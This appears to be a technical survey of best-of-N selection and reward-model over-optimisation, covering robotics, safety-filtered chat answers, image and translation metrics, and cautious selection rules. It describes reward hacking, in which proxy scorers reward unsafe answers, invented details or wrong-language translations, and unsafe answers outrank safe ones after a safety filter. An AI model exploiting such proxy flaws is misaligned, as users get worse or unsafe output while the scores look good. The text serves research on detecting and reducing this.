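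The declines in the paper come from smaller groups of tasks that the researchers picked out after seeing the results. In the hardest tasks involving people, with a simulator that predicted too strong a response, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, a difference of six runs out of 50. With 18 runs per case instead of 10, it still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the average predicted score fell too, so this isn't a clean case of the proxy reward rising while the true reward drops. In another example, handing over a can of soda, success fell from five runs in ten to one in ten.

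A separate analysis shows how selection can pick movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. For each decision in a fixed saved set, the researchers discarded every candidate movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the one with the most predicted progress from the rest. The chosen movement was unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Part of this increase may be because the researchers left out decisions where no candidate was predicted to be safe. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75.

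### Choosing among answers that pass a safety filter

Many chat systems discard candidates that a safety filter rejects, then return the highest-scoring one left. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (August 2026) tested whether a larger N makes the returned answer more or less safe. They used 714 harmful requests, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier then labelled the returned answer as safe or unsafe. Because that classifier is also a learned model, this check is weaker than an answer key or a test suite.

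A system like this can return an unsafe answer either because no safe answer passed the filter or because an unsafe one outscored all the safe ones. The researchers counted these cases separately, then repeated the test with a newer reward model, Skywork-V2, in place of Beaver.

| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answer is unsafe | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
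| No safe answer passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) More samples nearly always supplied a safe alternative, so coverage improved. But Beaver ranked an unsafe answer first often enough to more than cancel this benefit. Skywork-V2 did so less than half as often, and a larger N made the system safer. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the ranking alone determined whether extra samples helped. With Beaver and a different filter, ShieldGemma, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.

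Wachi and colleagues also simulated an extreme case in which 39% of all answers were safe and passed the filter, and only 1% were unsafe and passed. When the reward model's errors were five times larger on the unsafe answers, about 2% of returned answers were unsafe at N = 1, and nearly all were at N = 8,192. When the errors were the same size for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32. This matches the earlier analysis of larger errors on bad answers. It also shows that a filter that passes few unsafe answers gives little protection if the reward model choosing among the answers that pass makes larger errors on the unsafe ones.

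### How often true reward falls

The best available count comes from Gui and colleagues, who tested 65 combinations of reward model and task. At N = 32, extra sampling caused a clear loss in four of them (6%). All four were among the thirteen combinations on code, and none were among the 52 on other tasks. The 65 results aren't independent, because all thirteen reward models scored the same answers.

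The most useful evidence at larger N is on maths. Gui and colleagues tested four scorers, Tulu-3 8B and three Skywork-V2 models, on both MATH and GSM8K, with the question shown in the normal way and N up to 256. None of the eight accuracy curves had a clear decline, and the largest drop from a peak was 0.7 points. But seven of the eight peaked before N = 256, and five had peaked by N = 24. With these scorers, drawing 256 samples instead of 24 would probably waste computation and leave accuracy about the same. The clear declines on maths with normal input come from older or weaker scorers, such as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier after 400 samples and the smallest reward model in Huang and colleagues' GSM8K tests.

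*Tail Competition* offers one reason why declines are uncommon at ordinary N. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves. Right answers score higher on average by $\Delta$, but the standard deviation is larger for wrong answers by $s$. The best wrong answer's score then catches up with the best right answer's at roughly

$$N = e^{\Delta^2 / 2s^2}$$

If $\Delta$ is 1, this is about 7 for $s$ = 0.5, about 260 for $s$ = 0.3, and about 270,000 for $s$ = 0.2. Accuracy starts to fall at a somewhat smaller N, and the formula is only a rough guide when N is small. Still, a moderately good scorer can have a flaw that would ruin it at large enough N but never shows at the N people use.

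The robot and safety-filter studies can't be added to this count because one used deliberate errors and the other used harmful requests, which made failures likely. Even so, the robot's overall results improved slightly, and one of the two reward models in the safety study made the system safer. With scorers from 2024 and 2025 and up to a few hundred samples, a plateau is much more common than a real decline on tasks with checkable answers. The main exception is code, where the harm often starts with the second sample. Most of this evidence comes from small generators and short tasks, so it gives little indication of how often declines occur when today's strongest models work as agents for hours.

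## Checking the winner with a second metric

Summaries, translations and pictures have no answer key, and human judges and gold models are expensive. Researchers in these areas often use a cheaper check, in which they select the winner by one score and then report other scores that were not used in the selection.

Suppose the email summariser uses a reward model to pick the best of N summaries. A separate program could calculate the share of names and dates in the winning summary that also appear in the thread. If the winner's reward rises with N while that share falls, the reward model is probably giving higher scores to summaries with invented details.

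### How to read the second metric

A rise in the score used for selection is not evidence of better answers, because picking the highest-scoring answer would raise it even if the scores were random. Random scores would not change other metrics on average, so a change in a second metric is evidence that the scores reflect some property of the answers.

| Second metric as N grows | Most direct reading | What else could explain it |
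|---|---|---|
| Rises | The winners are better at something both metrics measure | Both metrics overrate the same kind of answer |
| Stays level | Selection isn't improving what this metric measures | The metric is too crude to register the improvement |
| Falls | Selection sacrifices something this metric measures | The metric penalises a harmless change |

How far to trust a rise depends on whether the two metrics make the same mistakes. Suppose each metric equals true quality plus an error, and that quality and both errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 100 answers by metric A raises A by about 3.5 points on average. Only about 1.8 of those points come from better quality, and the rest come from error.

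If metric B's errors are independent of A's, B rises by 1.8 points, which is the real gain. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, B rises by 2.7 points and overstates the gain by half. If the errors are identical, B overstates the gain as much as A does, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

### Pictures that look better but match the prompt less

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so best-of-N means generating N complete pictures and keeping the one with the highest score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with FLUX.1-dev, generating 96 pictures for each of 200 prompts.

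They selected by three scores in turn. Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate a picture's looks, regardless of the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt. ImageReward is a reward model trained on human ratings and rankings that cover both looks and match to the prompt. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also graded the winners out of 100.

| Picture chosen by | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
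|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

Selecting images by either Aesthetic Score or CLIPScore lowered the other score by 2% to 3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that Aesthetic Score favours highly stylised pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore gives little weight to visual quality. The Gemini grade rose in both cases, so the declines look more like a trade-off than a general loss of quality, although Gemini is also a learned scorer with its own errors.

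Whether the trade-off matters depends on the task. On T2I-CompBench, a set of 1,800 prompts that tests whether pictures match their prompts, selecting by Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting by CLIPScore raised it to 0.70.

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (October 2025), Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos ran the same three scorers on a different kind of generator, Infinity-2B. It is an *autoregressive* model, which builds a picture from coarse to fine, with each stage depending on the earlier ones. They reported results at several values of N for the same 200 prompts.

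| Picture chosen by | N | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetic Score | 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetic Score | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 54 | 5.91 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| CLIPScore | 195 | 5.88 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| CLIPScore | 390 | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 54 | 6.06 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
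| ImageReward | 195 | 6.05 | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| ImageReward | 390 | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

Looks and prompt agreement are again opposed, which makes it less likely that Ma and colleagues' small declines were chance. Most of the drop in CLIPScore from selecting by Aesthetic Score had happened by N = 54. CLIPScore was almost level from N = 54 to N = 390, so someone who measured only that range would have missed the drop.

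Selecting pictures by ImageReward barely changed the other two scores at any N, but it improved results on a more specific test, an extended version of T2I-CompBench. Choosing the best of 195 pictures raised the score for colours from 0.75 to 0.84 and for shapes from 0.47 to 0.62.

Selecting by ImageReward raised the score for spatial relations, such as whether a giraffe stands on the correct side, only from 0.26 to 0.27. Selecting by LLaVA-OneVision, a larger model that can answer questions about pictures, raised it to 0.36 with the same generator and the same N. Infinity-2B was therefore generating more correct layouts than ImageReward selected, and the scorer caused the plateau. LLaVA-OneVision took 20 times as long per picture as ImageReward.

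### Good pictures, less variety

A second metric can also measure a whole set of answers instead of a single answer. Ma and colleagues used another generator to make pictures of named classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the pictures that an image classifier matched most strongly to the requested class, and reported two common measures of the results.

The *Inception Score* is high when a classifier confidently recognises what each picture shows and the set covers many classes. *FID* (Fréchet inception distance) compares the generated set with a set of real photographs, and lower is better. If pictures had only one measurable feature, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it would be

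$$\text{FID} = (\mu_{\text{generated}} - \mu_{\text{real}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{generated}} - \sigma_{\text{real}})^2$$

FID itself does the same for many features at once, so a generated set with exactly the right average but too little variety gets a worse score.

As the search went on, the Inception Score kept improving, but past a certain point FID began to get worse. Ma and colleagues give two explanations. The selected pictures may overfit to the quirks of the classifier that chose them. They may also cluster around the most recognisable examples of each class, which reduces variety. Ma and colleagues think the loss of variety affected FID more.

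Two further measurements support these findings. Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, went up, while recall, the share of real pictures that the generated set covers, went down. If the system always returns the most typical dog, that doesn't matter to someone who wants one picture of a dog, but it matters a good deal to someone who needs 10,000 varied dogs to train another model.

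Ma and colleagues also tried searches that use scores as they go, for example by making small changes to the noise behind the best picture so far. These reduced the FID problem, but it returned when the search took larger steps. On the 200 text prompts, with equal compute, such searches reached Aesthetic Scores of 6.31 and 6.33, against 6.38 for best-of-N, with CLIPScore still at 0.70 and 0.69. Staying near a random starting point seems to have reduced the problem, since the scorer was no better than before.

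### Summaries chosen by word overlap

In an early comparison of this kind, Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They selected the winner using either one of three reward models or ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. People then compared the winners with human-written summaries. Approval peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, for summaries chosen by ROUGE than for those chosen by any of the reward models.

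Selecting summaries by ROUGE would be pointless in deployment, because ROUGE needs a human-written summary of the same text to compare them with. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to test the metrics.

ROUGE would also have been a poor second metric. It agreed with human choices on about 57% of pairs from the early models, but only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The later pairs were harder to judge, since people's agreement with one another also fell, from about 70% to 60%, but the larger reward model still matched human choices 62% of the time.

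The models trained on human feedback also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models they improved on, even though people preferred the summaries from the feedback-trained models. A researcher who looked only at ROUGE would have concluded that the training had failed.

### Translation metrics that make the same mistakes

Machine translation has dozens of automatic metrics, so researchers can check how much of an inflated score on one metric carries over to others. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them using various metrics. One was MetricX-QE, a neural network that estimates translation error without a reference translation. The table compares the translations selected using MetricX-QE with the model's *greedy* translations, which are generated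 at temperature 0.

| Metric | Type | Greedy translation | Best of 128 by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | Used for selection | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | Same family | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Another neural metric | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | Another neural metric | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | Another neural metric | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | Overlap of letter sequences with a reference | 57.2 | 49.3 |
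| sentBLEU | Overlap of words with a reference | 26.4 | 17.6 |

The estimated error fell by 70% on the metric used for selection and by 43% on a closely related metric. Scores on several other neural metrics also improved, which would usually count as independent confirmation. But human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, using a professional-style method, and judged the selected translations worse than those from greedy decoding. The difference was significant for English to Malayalam.

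Several metrics all showed an improvement that people didn't see. This doesn't establish that quality fell as N grew, because Kovacs and colleagues tested only one value of N, 128, and a greedy translation may be better than a typical random draw, as greedy answers were in Hou's maths tests.

In one Chinese passage, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Choosing the candidate most similar to the others, as measured by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL, produced a fluent English sentence saying that the item was out of stock. Both metrics scored this mistranslation above the greedy translation, which had the right meaning, while COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL scored it below.

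*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference and attributes it to neural metrics having similar designs and training data. When COMET22 was used to select among 20 English-to-Chinese translations of each passage, roughly a third of the passages caused the disagreement between COMET22 and chrF. On the rest, the two metrics mostly moved in the same direction. Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. For Chinese to English, selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average grade it gave from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET22 score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

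Pombal and colleagues propose a way to correct the inflated scores. Using translations that were not selected with the inflated metric, they fit a model that predicts that metric's score from the scores of several other metrics. They then apply the model to the selected translations and replace the inflated scores with the predicted ones. On 2024 contest data, the corrected scores ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The method can't correct an error that all the other metrics share.

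The organisers of WMT, an annual translation contest, faced this problem in 2025. In August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use a quality metric to choose among several candidates. In November, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reported that Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but that human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. Metric interference would produce such a gap, though a contest result can't isolate the cause.

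### The same warning, right and wrong

It would be a mistake to conclude from Kovacs and colleagues' tests, where word overlap fell and people disliked the result, that word overlap is more trustworthy than neural metrics. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) show why in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used an earlier CometKiwi model to select among up to 1,024 translations, with five generators of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

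For widely used languages, neural metrics kept rising with N, while the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around N = 16 to 32 and then fell slightly. For English to Japanese, four bilingual raters scored 50 passages per generator. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.7 at N = 1 to 67.4 at N = 1,024, above the 14-billion-parameter model's 60.2 at N = 1. A smaller model never scored above a larger one on the overlap metrics, so they greatly understated the gain.

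However, people rated outputs only at N = 1 and N = 1,024, so their ratings can't show whether the small decline in overlap after N = 32 reflected a real drop in quality.

For English to Icelandic, by contrast, the overlap metrics fell substantially for every generator except the largest, while all the neural metrics kept rising. In one example, the selected translation at N = 1 was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. At N = 1,024, it was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The generator seems to have been unable to produce good Icelandic for that passage, and the scorer then rewarded fluent text in the wrong language. Here the fall in word overlap correctly indicated a problem, and the agreement among neural metrics was not evidence of better translation.

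### Setting up a useful check

A second metric should use a different source of information from the first, such as a test suite, a lookup of the facts or a person. Metrics with different names can still share a source. For example, the similarity scores in Sketch2Code, a benchmark for turning sketches into web pages, all compare the result with the same target page, so a fault in that page affects every score.

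Two accurate metrics should agree, so high agreement is a problem only when it comes from shared errors. A developer with some human ratings can test for this by converting both metrics to the ratings' scale, subtracting the human rating from each score, and checking whether the differences are correlated. The test should include high-scoring answers as well as ordinary ones.

It also helps to choose the second metrics, and decide how large a drop would be unacceptable, before seeing any results. If someone tests ten independent metrics at the usual 5% level when nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. Planning in advance also requires deciding on trade-offs, such as how much visual appeal a user would give up for a picture that follows the prompt.

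A second metric stops being an independent check once it influences the choice of answer. This happens when a developer combines it with other scorers into one selection score, but also when they try twenty settings and keep the one that scores best on it, or choose the N at which it peaks. Testing the chosen setting on fresh prompts removes the part of the gain that was luck, but any systematic error in the metric remains, so confirming the gain takes another metric or human judgement.

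Human ratings on a sample are the most useful addition. Raters can compare answers from only N = 1, a moderate N and the largest N, without knowing which is which. If people prefer the selected answer 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split at the 5% level. A 55% preference takes about 800. The sample for estimating the average should be random. Reading a separate batch of the answers on which the metrics disagree most can show why they disagree, as it did with the Icelandic output.

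Plotting each metric against N, starting at 1 and doubling, shows where it stops improving or starts getting worse. If the second metric levels off, raters can compare the winner with the losing candidates that the second metric scored highest. If some of those are clearly better, the selecting score ranked them too low. If raters find nothing better among them or in a random sample of the other losers, the base model is the more likely cause of the plateau.

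## Experiments with more cautious selection rules

When a scorer overrates some candidates, a system can choose more cautiously among the same candidates. InferenceTimePessimism, described earlier, does this. Other rules combine several scorers, favour candidates that resemble the rest, make the choice partly random, or lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. Each has drawbacks, such as needing extra scoring or labelled examples for tuning, or rejecting good answers that look suspicious.

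### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores every candidate with several reward models, in the hope that an answer which fools one of them won't fool the others. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores:

- The mean of all the scores.
- The worst case, which is the lowest score that any member gives.
- An uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores.

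Suppose five reward models all give one email summary a 7, and give another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 12. The second summary has the higher mean, 7.2 to 7, because the single 12 outweighs the four 6s. The first has the higher worst-case score, 7 to 6, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score, 7 to 4.3 if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Each ensemble combined five small proxies that differed only in their random seeds. With consistent labels, all three rules raised the gold reward at N = 12,500 by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation in either condition, but the plain mean showed some with the flipped labels.

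Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion about this approach, which had looked close to a solution. They pretrained five language models and turned each into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

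For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often the selected summary beat an ordinary one, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models sharing one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from separate pretraining runs | 90% |

Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, with all five members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. This takes much less compute than pretraining five separate models, but with either kind, every candidate has to be scored five times.

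Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chat model against one, the share of answers containing lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries from a model trained in the same way doubled in length. The ensemble members all gave these answers high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Best-of-N can't amplify such patterns as much, but if 8% of a model's answers contain lists, a set of 64 will almost always include one for the ensemble to select.

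Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. If J scorers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared part of the error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every scorer adds two points for length, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

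Later test results in robotics are also mixed. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found that ensembles helped on some simulated robot tasks but did worse than alternative remedies on others.

### Favouring candidates that resemble the rest

If the answers that fool a scorer tend to be odd ones, it may help to give each candidate a bonus for resembling the others. Jinnai and colleagues' regularised best-of-N picks the candidate *y* with the highest value of

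$$r(y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(y, y_j)$$

where *r* is the proxy reward. To measure similarity, a small language model turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the rule compares the directions of these lists. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary best-of-N. With a very large $\beta$ it returns the most typical candidate, whatever its reward.

Because this rule selects partly by similarity, the researchers graded the selected answers with a separate gold model, Eurus. They drew up to 128 answers per prompt from two base models and selected among them with three weak proxies, whose rankings correlated with Eurus's at 0.32 to 0.40. On general instructions and on dialogues testing helpfulness and harmlessness, the combined rule beat both best-of-N and similarity alone in most settings. However, the advantage could shrink or vanish when the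 gold model was closely related to the proxy.

Penalising KL divergence instead didn't improve on best-of-N in most cases. KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated answers, while a similarity measure treats them as nearly the same.

The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the type of prompt, so each new combination needs its own tuning. The researchers tuned on 1,000 prompts with gold scores, but found that tuning on about ten was enough to beat best-of-N. If human judges replaced the gold model, they would have to rate at most 1,280 answers for ten prompts with 128 candidates each, and far fewer if they rated only the answers that some value of $\beta$ would select.

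With the similarity measure used in these experiments, the work of comparing candidates needs to grow only in proportion to N. Scaling the candidates' lists of numbers to equal length, averaging them once, and comparing each candidate with that average gives the same result as comparing every pair. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method impractical because comparing every pair takes work that grows with the square of N. That growth would be a real problem for a similarity measure that has to read both texts together.

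A more basic weakness is that typical answers aren't always right. If nine out of ten candidates make the same mistake on a maths problem, the one right answer gets the smallest bonus.

### Choosing partly at random

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and returns candidate *i* with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the earlier example where low-scoring wrong answers, right answers and overrated answers score 0, 0.8 and 1, soft best-of-N gives these results with a very large number of samples:

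| $\lambda$ | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 8 | 97% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 40 | 6% |

The best setting does about as well as best-of-24, the peak for ordinary best-of-N, and it keeps that accuracy however many samples the system draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound that helps to explain this. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

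$$\log\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

which approaches $\lambda$ as N grows, whereas the usual bound for best-of-N grows without limit. In their analysis and experiments, softening the choice helped most when the proxy was poor.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another random rule, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many samples. The rule has only $\mu$ to tune and is meant to approximate the distribution with the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of that distribution.

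Best-of-Poisson doesn't protect against over-optimisation unless someone chooses $\mu$ well. In the same example, a $\mu$ of about 25 gives a right answer 97% of the time, but a $\mu$ of 999 (1,000 samples on average) does so only 37% of the time. Best-of-N has the same figures at its peak and at N = 1,000.

### Tuning with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds the setting for best-of-N, soft best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson at which true reward peaks. It requires a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile, then searches for the setting at which a small change no longer alters the average true reward. For soft best-of-N, this happens when proxy score and true reward are no longer correlated among the answers the rule tends to return. Up to that point, those with higher proxy scores have higher true rewards on average,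 so increasing $\lambda$ raises the average true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues first compared tuned soft best-of-N with best-of-N on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy match the true reward except near the top of the ranking, where they reversed it so that higher scores meant lower true reward. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once both used about 50 samples or more.

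They then used small trained proxies and a gold model, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score rose and then fell under best-of-N, tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak and stayed there. If a proxy's scores conflict with the gold model's throughout, the best setting is $\lambda = 0$, and the system would do as well with one sample and no scorer.

HedgeTune needs little computation, since it only solves an equation, but the labels can be expensive. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a language-model judge or a slower reward model, though that scorer's errors then affect the tuned setting. If only human comparisons are available, they recommend trying several settings and keeping the best. Labelling random answers is also inefficient when tuning for large N, because few of them rank near the top. It would be better to score many answers and label mostly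 the highest-scoring ones.

With real reward models, more cautious selection rules help mainly in the same few bad cases where a cap on N helps. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a rank-based version of soft best-of-N gained 9.2 points over best-of-32 in the six coding combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than average. Across all 65 combinations it gained only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

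### Marking down unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a method called caution, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that looks unlike those in a training set. The idea comes from curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a program seeks out situations it can't yet predict.

1. Generate ordinary answers from the base model and run them through the reward model, recording its internal activity partway through.
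2. Train a second, smaller network to predict that activity from the text.
3. For each new candidate, measure the prediction error. It should be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for strange ones.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of reward minus $\lambda$ times the prediction error.

The researchers trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K questions and used OASST, a weak reward model, to select among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B. They then applied the same predictor to two harder sets, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the second of which contains reasoning tasks from other fields. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

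| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, cautious selection removed most of the decline and scored about three points higher than the reward model did at its best N, so tuning N with the same reward model could not have matched it.

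On the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward, and combining them still left a large decline on BIG-Bench Hard. The reward model was pushing selection towards wrong answers, and the penalty only partly offset this. The reward model's best result on BIG-Bench Hard was 17.3%, over a range of N that included N = 1, so a single random draw scored at most that. The penalty alone must therefore have beaten random choice by at least five points, so familiarity was itself a useful sign of correctness.

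Some of that gain may come from formatting. The prompt for the maths questions included an instruction to give the final number after a special mark. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a wrong answer without the mark from 1st place to 996th out of 1,000. In another, it moved a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to 1st. A simple format check might achieve part of the same gain with less computation.

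Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels, and scoring with it takes about as much compute as running the reward model a second time. Choosing $\lambda$, however, requires some answers with known correctness. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

Larger predictors predicted the reward model's internal activity with about half the error, but gave slightly lower final accuracy than most of the small ones. The researchers think the larger predictors also became too good at predicting this activity for unusual answers, so those answers no longer stood out.

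### Reading the shape of the scores

The rules so far apply the same degree of caution to every prompt. Best-of-Tails, from Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjusts it according to the scores of the candidates. With scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum and sorted from highest to lowest, it takes the top K, where K is about the square root of N, and calculates

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$

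This is known as a Hill estimate. It is large when the leading scores are much closer to the maximum than the next score down. If that next score is 0.90 and the leaders are all at 0.95, $\kappa$ is 0.69. If the leaders are all at 0.91, it is 0.11. The rule then sets

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

and picks a candidate at random with weight $[1 + (\alpha-1)r/\lambda]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. When $\alpha$ is near 1, this is soft best-of-N, which strongly favours the top scores. When $\alpha$ is 2, the weights rise only in a straight line with the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism. With $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, the two examples give an $\alpha$ of 1.87 and 1.51, so the rule is more cautious when the leaders stand well clear of the rest.

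Hsu and colleagues tested this with three base models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions, for N up to 1,024. Accuracy under best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically peaked and then declined as N grew. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism. It showed the same pattern on general instructions graded by a gold model.

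The calculation adds almost no computation, since the system has already scored the candidates. But the estimate is noisy below about 50 samples and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters. K, $\kappa_0$ and $\lambda$ also need checking against known results.

The main objection is that the shape of the scores doesn't show whether the top-scoring answers are right. Two prompts could have identical lists of scores, with the top ten answers all right for one and all wrong for the other, and any rule that uses only the scores would treat them alike. In the maths and multiple-choice tests, Hsu and colleagues set $\kappa_0$ to the median $\kappa$ over all prompts, so half the prompts get an $\alpha$ above 1.5, and would even if the scorer were perfect.

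In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the top scores predicted no better than chance where limiting N would help. This is only indirect evidence against Best-of-Tails, because the spread measure isn't the Hill estimate and the researchers lacked the data to run Best-of-Tails. The method could still work well on average if certain shapes of score distribution tend to come with larger errors in common reward models. A developer can't know whether this holds for a new reward model without checking some answers.

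### The price of caution

Cautious selection also lowers accuracy when the scorer is right. Suppose one of 512 candidates is correct and scores 1, while the other 511 are wrong and score 0.8. Best-of-N returns the correct one every time. Soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 8$, the best setting in the earlier example, returns it about 1% of the time. Rules that favour typical or familiar answers can also reject it, because a rare correct answer may look as unusual as a mistake.

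The rules in this section can stop accuracy from falling as N grows, but they cannot return an answer that the base model never produced. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 95% of sets of 512 attempts contain no correct answer.

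## Experiments comparing feedback with repeated sampling

Iterative feedback might help when right answers are too rare for better selection to work, because it changes the prompt. But any method that makes six attempts and keeps the best usually beats a single attempt, so the useful comparison is with best-of-N using the same amount of compute. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of feedback omitted this comparison. They made it for IAD on three tasks, in a version of their paper titled *Review, Refine, Repeat*.

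### How IAD works

IAD starts with one ordinary answer, then repeatedly prompts the model for a better one, showing it the best and worst answers so far. A new answer replaces the best if it scores higher than the best, or the worst if it scores lower than the worst. After N answers, the user gets the best one.

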